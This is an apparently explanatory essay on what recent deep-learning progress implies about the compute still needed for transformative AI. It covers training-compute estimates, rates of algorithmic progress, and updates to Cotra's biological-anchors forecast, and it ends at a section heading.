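# What Recent Deep-Learning Progress Says About the Compute Still Needed for Transformative AI

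## The question and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Engineers feed examples to a large network of adjustable numbers and correct the numbers a little each time, until the network does its task well. This process is called training, the resulting network is called a model, and the computation used to train it is called compute. Since about 2012, leading AI companies have rapidly increased the compute they use to train their largest models. Forecasters who want to know when AI might become transformative, changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did, therefore often ask how much compute it would take to train such an AI and how far the field still is from that amount. They disagree about what the growth so far implies for the answer.

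Much of the disagreement goes back to a single chart. It appeared in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute behind 15 well-known results, from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. The compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, roughly a factor of ten each year, and had grown more than 300,000-fold in all. At the pace of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, with a doubling every two years, it would have grown 7-fold. (Texts from 2018 often have slightly different numbers. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes OpenAI's original wording, which had 3.5 months and an 18-month Moore's law.)

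Where a paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute by multiplying the operations per example by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion paired additions and multiplications to classify an image, and about three times as many to learn from one. Its training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which took roughly 4.7e17 operations, or 47 followed by 16 zeros. Where a paper gave less detail, they estimated compute from the hardware's speed and the training time. For AlexNet, two graphics chips running for five to six days at a third of their rated speed give about 5e17 operations. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that spans a factor of 300,000.

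OpenAI observed that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, at least within many existing areas, and that companies could afford to buy more. The hardware for the largest runs then cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". The forum post *On AI and Compute* (2019) describes a stronger reaction that was probably common at first, which was that Moore's law had led to personal computers and the internet, so a trend more than five times faster should bring huge advances very soon. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can). Ben Garfinkel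 reports this in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the same chart. He argued that if the field had used far more compute than people thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought.

A separate argument concerned only how long the growth could last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called its rate "astoundingly fast" and asked where it would lead; most of the growth came from larger budgets and only a little from cheaper chips. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with the roughly ten that the trend implied. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or about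 every ten months for the very largest models. They suspected that the earlier analyses had too few data points and had combined two different trends. *Trends in AI*, the dashboard of the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, shows compute for frontier language models growing fivefold per year from 2020 to November 2026. Compute has therefore kept growing rapidly, though not at OpenAI's exact rate, and the meaning of that growth is still disputed.

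### The quantities

The target is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. People often underestimate how large a change this means. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser contrasted it with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually denotes a far smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the original industrial revolution changed them far more than anything else, including the Black Death and both world wars. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* sets a numerical threshold, the first year in which the world's output exceeds 130% of its previous peak.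 At ordinary growth of around 3% a year, output takes nine years to grow that much. To cover cases that output statistics would miss, the framework also counts the same jump in energy use or a fall in the human population below one billion.

This definition concerns AI's effects on the world and leaves open what the AI is like inside. Nobody has to settle whether a machine can have feelings, but a forecaster has little to measure. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained how she handles this problem in the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She asks how much compute it would take to train a single model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it were at work everywhere.

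Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training AlexNet took 4.7e17 of them. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Because the amounts are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so the 300,000-fold growth in OpenAI's chart is about 5.5 OOMs. When factors are multiplied, their OOMs are added, so ten times the compute combined with methods a hundred times better makes three OOMs.

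Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model, excluding the compute later used to run it. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its data is Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP. An outside estimate, from Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest run of 2026 at about 1.3e27 FLOP. That figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast general collection of data.

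Raw FLOP are not comparable across years because researchers keep finding better methods. Algorithmic progress is the resulting fall in the training compute needed to reach a given ability. By 2019, for instance, the best image classifier needed about 44 times fewer FLOP to match AlexNet's accuracy than AlexNet had needed in 2012. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes this result from Cotra's report, which relied on it. The same essay cites a gain of about 3-fold a year for recent frontier models. This rate is the least certain number in the subject. A December 2025 post is titled *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, but its author conceded in the discussion that contaminated tests and models tuned to the benchmarks could inflate such figures.

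Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year, here 2020. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report for Open Philanthropy has the fullest treatment of the idea, gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. At 3-fold a year, the gain is larger and reaches about 730-fold after six years, so a 2026 training run of 1.3e27 FLOP amounts to roughly 1e30 FLOP of effective compute.

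Required compute is the effective compute at which someone could first train a transformative model. Nobody knows it, so forecasters state it as a probability distribution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reasoned from the computing power of the human brain, and for models built like existing neural networks she reached medians from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP. The spread comes mostly from uncertainty about roughly how long a model must act before its actions can be evaluated in training, which could be anywhere from a second to years. Davidson's median is 1e36 FLOP, for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work. Epoch AI's 2023 figure is centred near 1e32 FLOP, give or take 3 orders of magnitude, but it assumes 2023 methods. With 2020 methods, the same model would need about 27 times more compute, or about 3e33 FLOP. Such estimates therefore need to be converted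 to the same base year before they are compared.

The remaining compute gap is the required compute divided by the largest effective compute so far, expressed in OOMs. Davidson's median for required compute is 1e36 and the largest effective compute today is 1e30, so the gap is 6 OOMs.

### Requirement, gap and years

People often slide between the total requirement, the gap that remains and the time until it closes. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's work, keeps the amount of compute required apart from the date at which it becomes affordable. A simple relation connects the two:

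years until transformative AI = remaining gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs of effective compute gained per year

Davidson also divided a gap in OOMs by a yearly pace, but his gap runs from AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. At 0.5 OOMs a year, his 4 OOMs take 8 years. For the remaining gap, the 2026 essay on Cotra's forecast reports that compute in the largest runs grew about 3.6-fold a year and methods improved 3-fold, for a combined 10.7-fold, or about one OOM a year. At that pace, a gap of 6 OOMs would take six years. Using Epoch AI's more recent figure of fivefold yearly growth in training compute, the pace is about 1.2 OOMs a year and the gap would take five years. Both results assume a steady pace and carry all the uncertainty in the 1e36 figure.

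The gap can shrink without anyone learning anything about the requirement. GPT-3, the largest language model in 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. Someone who then put the requirement at 1e36 FLOP would have seen a gap of 13 OOMs. If they still put it at 1e36 today, the gap is 6. It shrank only because companies bought more chips and researchers improved their methods. Everyone in the debate can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the abilities that have and haven't appeared since 2020 should change the 1e36 estimate.

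Timelines can also shorten while the requirement and the gap stay the same. If compute doubles every two years, it grows by 0.15 OOMs a year and takes 40 years to grow by 6 OOMs. At the pace in OpenAI's chart, the same growth takes less than six years. A reader in 2018 who had assumed the slower pace therefore had good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, provided the faster pace could last. The optimists and Garfinkel disagree about whether the chart was also evidence about the size of the gap.

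### Three positions, and what counts as evidence

Some people argue that the remaining gap is probably smaller than it seemed before the boom, because models have picked up abilities that many expected to need far more compute. Others argue that the gap is larger, because the field has scaled up compute by many orders of magnitude without reaching transformative AI, and each step up has cost more than the one before. A third group considers the record weak evidence either way, for two reasons. First, investors may misjudge the field, in which case their spending is evidence of little beyond their own beliefs. This weakens the efficient-market argument, which holds that if transformative AI were already affordable, some company would have built it or prices would reflect it. Second, the field may be in a compute overhang, with much more compute available than anyone has chosen to put into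 AI. If so, the lack of transformative AI so far is little evidence of what affordable compute could do.

A forecaster can weigh these claims with Bayes' rule, which turns a prior (the probabilities assigned before the new evidence) into a posterior (the probabilities after it). Take two hypotheses, a gap of 3 OOMs and a gap of 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the gap is 3, divided by the probability of seeing it if the gap is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and that some new ability had a 60% chance of appearing by now under the small gap but only a 20% chance under the large one. The ratio is 3, so the probability of the small gap rises from 50% to 75%. If the chances were 60% and 55%, it would rise only to 52%, however surprising the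 ability was. The growth in OpenAI's chart is therefore poor evidence by itself about the requirement, because companies would probably have bought more compute under either hypothesis, so long as their models kept becoming more useful. The abilities that models gained from the extra compute, and those they still lack, can better distinguish the hypotheses.

The first step is to count the compute and money that companies have already spent, which shows the most compute anyone has used. The next is to lower the probability of compute requirements that the field has already met without producing transformative AI. Gains in capability then help estimate how far AI still is from being transformative, and investment and market prices help estimate what informed people with money at stake believe. Both estimates depend on how much affordable compute has gone unused, so the next step is to check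 for an overhang. It makes sense only after that check to divide the remaining gap by the pace at which it is closing, which gives the years left, and to compare the method with forecasts old enough to be partly checked against events.

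## Counting the compute and money already spent

The count starts with single training runs. Developers of the largest models often don't publish the details, so most figures for recent models are outside estimates, and some are much more reliable than others.

### How to estimate a training run

When a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from, anyone can calculate the compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database, has a rule for language models. Multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data) and the number of passes through the data. The six covers one multiplication and one addition per parameter when the model processes a token, plus twice as much work to correct the parameters afterwards. GPT-3 has 175 billion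 parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP. (To the nearest power of ten, this is 1e23.)

If a developer keeps a model's size secret but something is known about the hardware, Epoch AI estimates compute from the chips used and how long they ran, as OpenAI did for AlexNet. Large runs usually reach 30–50% of the chips' rated speed. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At a third of that speed, the run comes to 2.1e25 FLOP, which is also the estimate in Epoch AI's list of the largest models. The inputs are secondhand, though, and Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" figure, which could be wrong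 by a factor of 31 either way.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The errors are probably larger for new models, because better methods raise their scores without extra compute, which makes the estimates too high. These estimates also can't be used to measure how much ability a given amount of compute produces, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

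| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7e17 | Operations counted from the paper |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | Published size and data |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Leaked chip numbers and running time |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with Anthropic's earlier models |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | Public statements by its developer, xAI |
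| Claude Mythos | 2026 | 1e27 to 1.3e27 | Outside estimates, partly from Anthropic's total supply of compute |

The estimates in the most recent rows are among the weakest. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI considers anything from 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP likely. Its Grok 4 estimate combines what xAI disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, with assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from there, and Epoch AI describes xAI's statements as often vague. But even a 31-fold error is only 1.5 OOMs, and the table spans more than nine.

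### Why published growth rates differ

From AlexNet to a 1e27 FLOP run in 2026, record training compute grew about two billion-fold, or nearly fivefold a year. Measured from GPT-3 to the same run, it grew only about fourfold a year. The second rate is lower because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, not because growth slowed in 2020. Epoch AI avoids this problem by fitting a trend to the five largest language models at each date. That trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, compared with about 3,000-fold for the record-holders alone. It gives a growth rate of fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

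The choice of models and starting year matters too. Epoch AI finds 4.4-fold growth a year for AI models of all kinds since 2010. In 2024 it recommended a range of four- to fivefold a year for both notable and frontier models.

An estimate of about 3.6-fold growth a year can result from missing data alone. Epoch AI split the growth in compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). Multiplied together, these make about 3.6-fold, but compute measured directly grew 4.2-fold a year over the same period. Epoch AI doesn't know the chip type, number of chips and running time for every model, so the three rates describe different sets of models. When it used only the models with all three numbers, the product rose to 4.3-fold, and the difference from the direct measurement was not statistically significant. Over six years, fivefold annual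 growth produces about seven times as much compute as 3.6-fold growth, which is a difference of less than one order of magnitude.

### Where the growth came from

The growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in the FLOP that each dollar buys. On Epoch AI's current figures, the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth in compute. An older estimate of cost growth, from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, is lower, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). It spreads the price of the chips over their useful life and includes energy and staff.

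Longer runs are easy to count twice. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much, so its length is already part of the spending. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If so, the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost is the product of 1.4-fold from longer runs and 2.5-fold from spending more on each day of training. Including algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year gives roughly the following breakdown, though the rates come from somewhat different periods.

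| Source of growth | Factor per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| More spending per day of training | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| More FLOP per dollar | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | about 16 | 1.2 |

Higher spending therefore accounts for a little under half of the growth in effective compute, and cheaper chips for only about a seventh. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, based on 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at about $2 an hour. At the same price per FLOP, a training run of 1e27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion.

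### Converting today's runs into 2020 terms

With methods improving 3-fold a year for six years, a training run of 1e27 FLOP is equivalent to 1e27 × 729, or about 7e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is still about 6 orders of magnitude below Davidson's median requirement.

The result depends heavily on how fast methods improve each year. If they improved half as fast in OOMs, the rate would be 1.7-fold a year and the six-year gain 27-fold. The same run would then be equivalent to only 2.7e28 FLOP in 2020 terms, leaving a gap of 7.6 OOMs. If they improved twice as fast, the rate would be 9-fold a year and the gain about 530,000-fold. The run would then be equivalent to 5.3e32 FLOP, leaving a gap of 3.3 OOMs. The gap differs by more than four OOMs between these two cases, whereas replacing the estimate for Claude Mythos with the one for Grok 4 changes it by less than half an OOM.

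The usual figure of 3-fold comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. They analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any time, which is false. According to a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

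A newer estimate avoids relying on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Each generation of Meta's Llama models uses one recipe at several sizes, and comparing larger and smaller models within three generations gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. At that rate, a 1e27 FLOP training run in 2026 is equivalent to a run of nearly 5e31 FLOP using 2020 methods.

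The main weakness of this estimate is its sensitivity to k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress, and the estimated rate rises sharply. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different, and their full range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

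### Do better methods help all runs equally?

The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold. Even including generous figures from other studies for changes they could not test, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold.

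Scale explained much of the difference. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the Transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3e22 FLOP, the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023, they estimated that the switch had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and data, cut it by another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else cut it by a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains reduced the compute needed about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. However, the LSTM runs all used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the result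 rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so a figure in 2020 terms should not count the 352-fold saving as later progress. Without that saving, the reconstruction gives a gain of about 10-fold by 2023, whereas three years at 3-fold a year would give 27-fold. But the 10-fold excludes gains from better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The paper's rough figures for these are up to 3-fold and 1.7-fold, and including both would raise the total to almost 50-fold, though some of that gain must also predate 2020. So 3-fold a year is still a reasonable middle estimate for 2020 to 2023, even if much of it came from better data and larger runs and little from a series of new algorithms.

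The rows in the breakdown above are therefore not fully independent. If companies had kept training at 2012 scale, they would have seen only a small part of the measured algorithmic progress. A literature review described by Epoch AI similarly found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

More recent progress may have been faster. The February 2026 essay gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, including all training after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author finds this rate hard to reconcile with the visible changes in algorithms. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs look fairly similar. He thinks better data, including synthetic data (text written by other models), explain a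 large part of the gain. As evidence, he notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

If methods have improved fifty-fold a year since 2020, the top of that range, a 1e27 FLOP training run today is equivalent to more than 1e37 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is above Davidson's median requirement for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, and no such AI exists. Either methods have not improved that fast for six years, or the requirement is higher than his median.

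Some of the highest estimates measure progress in catching up with existing models rather than in reaching new abilities. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that the least compute any model needed to match an ability others had already reached fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Followers can save a great deal of compute by training on the output of stronger models, but the first developer to reach a new ability has no stronger model to copy. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of between 3-fold and 4-fold a year match by coincidence, since two concern the cost of training models and one concerns the cost of running them.

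### What the largest run leaves out

Pretraining compute can be a poor measure of progress, as GPT-5 shows. Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before, a pattern that would have put GPT-5 at about 1e27 FLOP. But OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by Transformer. GPT-5 was still a much better model. On Ho and colleagues' combined scale, it scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. That difference is about a typical year of progress at the frontier.

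OpenAI had practical reasons for the smaller run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. Researchers had also found that they could improve models more cheaply by using reinforcement learning to train them to reason through a problem before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Josh You expected no pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027, but outside estimates for Claude Mythos suggest that one had already happened by the spring of 2026.

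Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. Epoch AI's database records later fine-tuning separately from the main training figure, so whether a model's total includes reinforcement learning can depend on how its developer describes that stage. Chip time is also a poor guide to compute, because during reinforcement learning chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts one token at a time, and they reach a much smaller share of their rated speed when generating than in pretraining. Two stages that use the same chips for the same number of weeks can therefore differ several-fold in FLOP.

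A company's largest run is also only a small part of the compute it uses. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. That many chips could supply all the chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in about six days. But a company also needs its chips to serve customers and run experiments. One estimate cited by Transformer puts serving at 44% of OpenAI's compute. Experiments can take much of the rest, because developers test many training recipes at smaller scale before a large run.

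AI companies also spend far more on compute than a headline training run costs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A training run as expensive as Grok 4's would cost about a twentieth of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending, but the cost of a headline training run understates it by far more. The single run, about 1e27 FLOP, is still the right number for estimating what one model can do with a given amount of compute, but an estimate of how hard the field has searched for better methods should also include the thousands of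 smaller experiments.

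## Updating on the compute that has been tried without success

Companies have trained models with up to about 1e27 FLOP, or roughly 1e30 FLOP in 2020 terms, and nobody has yet built transformative AI. This makes it less likely that a small amount of compute is enough. The calculation has to start with a forecaster's prior over required compute, because the prior determines how much probability the small amounts lose and which larger amounts gain it.

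### Six guesses from biology

The best-known prior, which Cotra published in 2020, assumes the methods of that year and allows researchers two to five years to work out the details. Cotra considered six ways to estimate the computation needed to produce something like the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence.

All six depend on an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second. Cotra explained to Filan, the host of AXRP, that each synapse (a connection between neurons) fires about once a second, and that each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP.

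For the lifetime hypothesis, she multiplied this speed by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which gives 1e24 FLOP for a person growing from birth to peak productivity. She doubted that the methods of 2020 could learn as efficiently as a child. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Human-made objects also tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. "Somewhat arbitrarily", she multiplied the 1e24 by 1,000, for a median of 1e27.

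The evolution hypothesis is instead based on the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 1e21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, doing about 10,000 FLOP per second. That gives 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds of evolution.

Three hypotheses concern neural networks built much like existing ones, but large enough to use about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. Cotra estimated their training compute with this formula:

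training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, about 3e14. K and α convert the number of parameters into a number of training examples, and Cotra took α to be about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. H is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, and a generation for an animal under natural selection. H multiplies everything else, so a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times as much compute.

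The genome hypothesis keeps the brain-like speed and a horizon of years, but it assumes only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome.

| Hypothesis | What training would take with 2020 methods | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
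| Genome | A network with few parameters, with feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback typically after about a year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all of animal evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis allows | Not estimated | 10% |

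The weights are Cotra's judgments. She gave the lifetime hypothesis little weight partly because models had always needed far more examples than people do to learn a task. She was sceptical of the genome hypothesis because nobody builds networks with so few parameters for so much computation. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part", and that almost all the criticism she received was about them. When she tried equal weights as a check, the probability of transformative AI within 30 years stayed about the same, but the probabilities within five and ten years were quite different. The weights on the hypotheses that require the least compute therefore matter most to people who want to know whether transformative AI could come soon, and failed attempts mainly affect those same hypotheses.

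### The update in 2020

Cotra's curves gave some probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She corrected this with a simple rule, applied to each hypothesis:

1. Remove all probability below 1e23 FLOP, about the compute used to train AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019.
2. Leave probability above 1e27 FLOP unchanged.
3. In between, keep a share that rises evenly with each order of magnitude, so that a requirement of 1e24 keeps a quarter of its probability, 1e25 a half and 1e26 three quarters.
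4. Rescale what remains so that it adds up to 100%.

For a requirement of R FLOP between the two limits, the share kept is (log10 R − 23) / 4. This is a rough version of Bayes' rule, with the share as the chance that transformative AI would still not exist in 2020 if R FLOP were enough to train it.

The rule removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others. The median of the lifetime distribution rose from 1e27 to 1e28. The share of that distribution below 1e27 fell from 50% to about 29% (20 of the remaining 70 percentage points), so Cotra had made a very low requirement less likely without ruling it out.

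She also took the loss into account when she set the weights. She described it as "almost a factor of ~2" against the lifetime hypothesis, although removing 30% is only a factor of 1.4. Without the update, the hypothesis would have had roughly 7% to 10% of the weight instead of 5%.

The evidence was much stronger below 1e23 FLOP than above it, because researchers had already trained models with up to that much compute and seen what they could do. They had tried almost nothing between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, since even GPT-3 used only 3e23. The update in that range relied on what investors would have done. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and Cotra thought that if transformative AI had been that cheap, somebody would very probably have built it. She thought the lack of a $30 billion attempt was no evidence either way. People who expected transformative AI within about five years told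 her that she trusted markets too much and was ruling out their view in advance. She admitted to Filan that she was "sort of" doing so, though not absolutely.

Developers have since trained models throughout this range. With methods improving 3-fold a year, training GPT-4 took the equivalent of about 6e26 FLOP in 2020 terms, and training GPT-4.5, two years later, took about 1.6e28. Neither model was transformative, so Cotra was right to lower the probabilities in this range, at least for the methods developers have used. A forecaster can now replace her assumption about investors with the results of these training runs. Applying both would lower the probability of the same low requirements twice.

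### The same update with today's frontier

The obvious way to redo Cotra's update today is to raise the lower limit from 1e23 to 1e30. To approximate the effect, suppose that each hypothesis is a bell curve around its median, measured in OOMs, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Applying Cotra's 2020 rule to these curves removes 33% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 4% of each of the others, which is close to what she reported. Some of her curves are lopsided or narrower, so the following results are rough.

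| Hypothesis | Share of its 2020 distribution above 1e30 | Weight in 2020 | Weight after removing everything below 1e30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 38% | 5% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 65% | 20% | 16% |
| Genome | 81% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 86% | 30% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 96% | 15% | 17% |
| Evolution | 99% | 10% | 12% |
| None of these | 100% | 10% | 12% |

The lifetime hypothesis loses the most probability. Even after the 2020 update, its median was 1e28, two OOMs below today's frontier. The short-horizon hypothesis loses about a third of its distribution, and its median is only one OOM above the frontier. The other hypotheses lose much less.

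For all the hypotheses together, updating this prior on six years without success raises the median estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI from about 2.5e35 to 6e36 FLOP, or by 1.4 OOMs. The frontier rose by 7 OOMs over the same period, so the median gap between the frontier and the requirement shrank from 12.4 OOMs to 6.8.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors* goes further and calls the version with a horizon of seconds "ruled out", because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are now managing tasks that take hours. But those times describe the tasks a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model must act in training before it gets useful feedback. Some researchers she spoke to thought that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, and that the resulting skills would carry over to longer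 tasks. If so, a model trained mostly on short-horizon feedback could become transformative. The hypothesis also covers a wide range of compute requirements, most of which is still above the frontier.

The cutoff is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. At the faster rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the frontier is near 5e31. A cutoff there removes about half of the short-horizon distribution and nearly four fifths of the lifetime distribution.

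The newest models have also had little time to change the world. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model, if released into the world as it was then, would lead the economy to double within a couple of years. Economic statistics can't yet show whether a model from the spring of 2026 will have that effect. Grok 4 has been in use for more than a year, and at 3-fold annual progress it comes to about 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. A cautious forecaster might therefore remove all the probability up to about 1e29 FLOP and only part of the probability between 1e29 and 1e30.

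Cotra's rule also lowered the probability of compute requirements that nobody had tried but somebody could have afforded. In 2020 this range covered four OOMs, because companies had spent about $1 million on a training run when they could have spent billions. A run of 1e27 FLOP now costs about $1 billion, so if the lack of an attempt still stops being evidence at $30 billion, the range covers only about 1.5 OOMs. Lowering the probability of this range raises the median requirement by another 0.4 OOMs. The update therefore depends much less on investors' judgment than it did in 2020.

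The size of the update depends on how the six hypotheses are combined. Cotra's weighted mixture treats them as competing, so when those requiring less compute lose probability, those requiring more gain it. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* discusses other methods, including one from Bayesian statistics that treats several estimates as separate measurements of the same quantity and averages them, giving more weight to the precise ones. Averaging six equally wide bell curves this way gives one narrow curve centred near 1.5e34, with only about 1% of its probability below 1e30. The failures so far would then be almost no evidence. However, this method requires the errors in the estimates to be independent, and Cotra's six all use the same figure for the brain's speed, so the mixture better reflects how uncertain the answer is.

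### Why "not yet" can point either way

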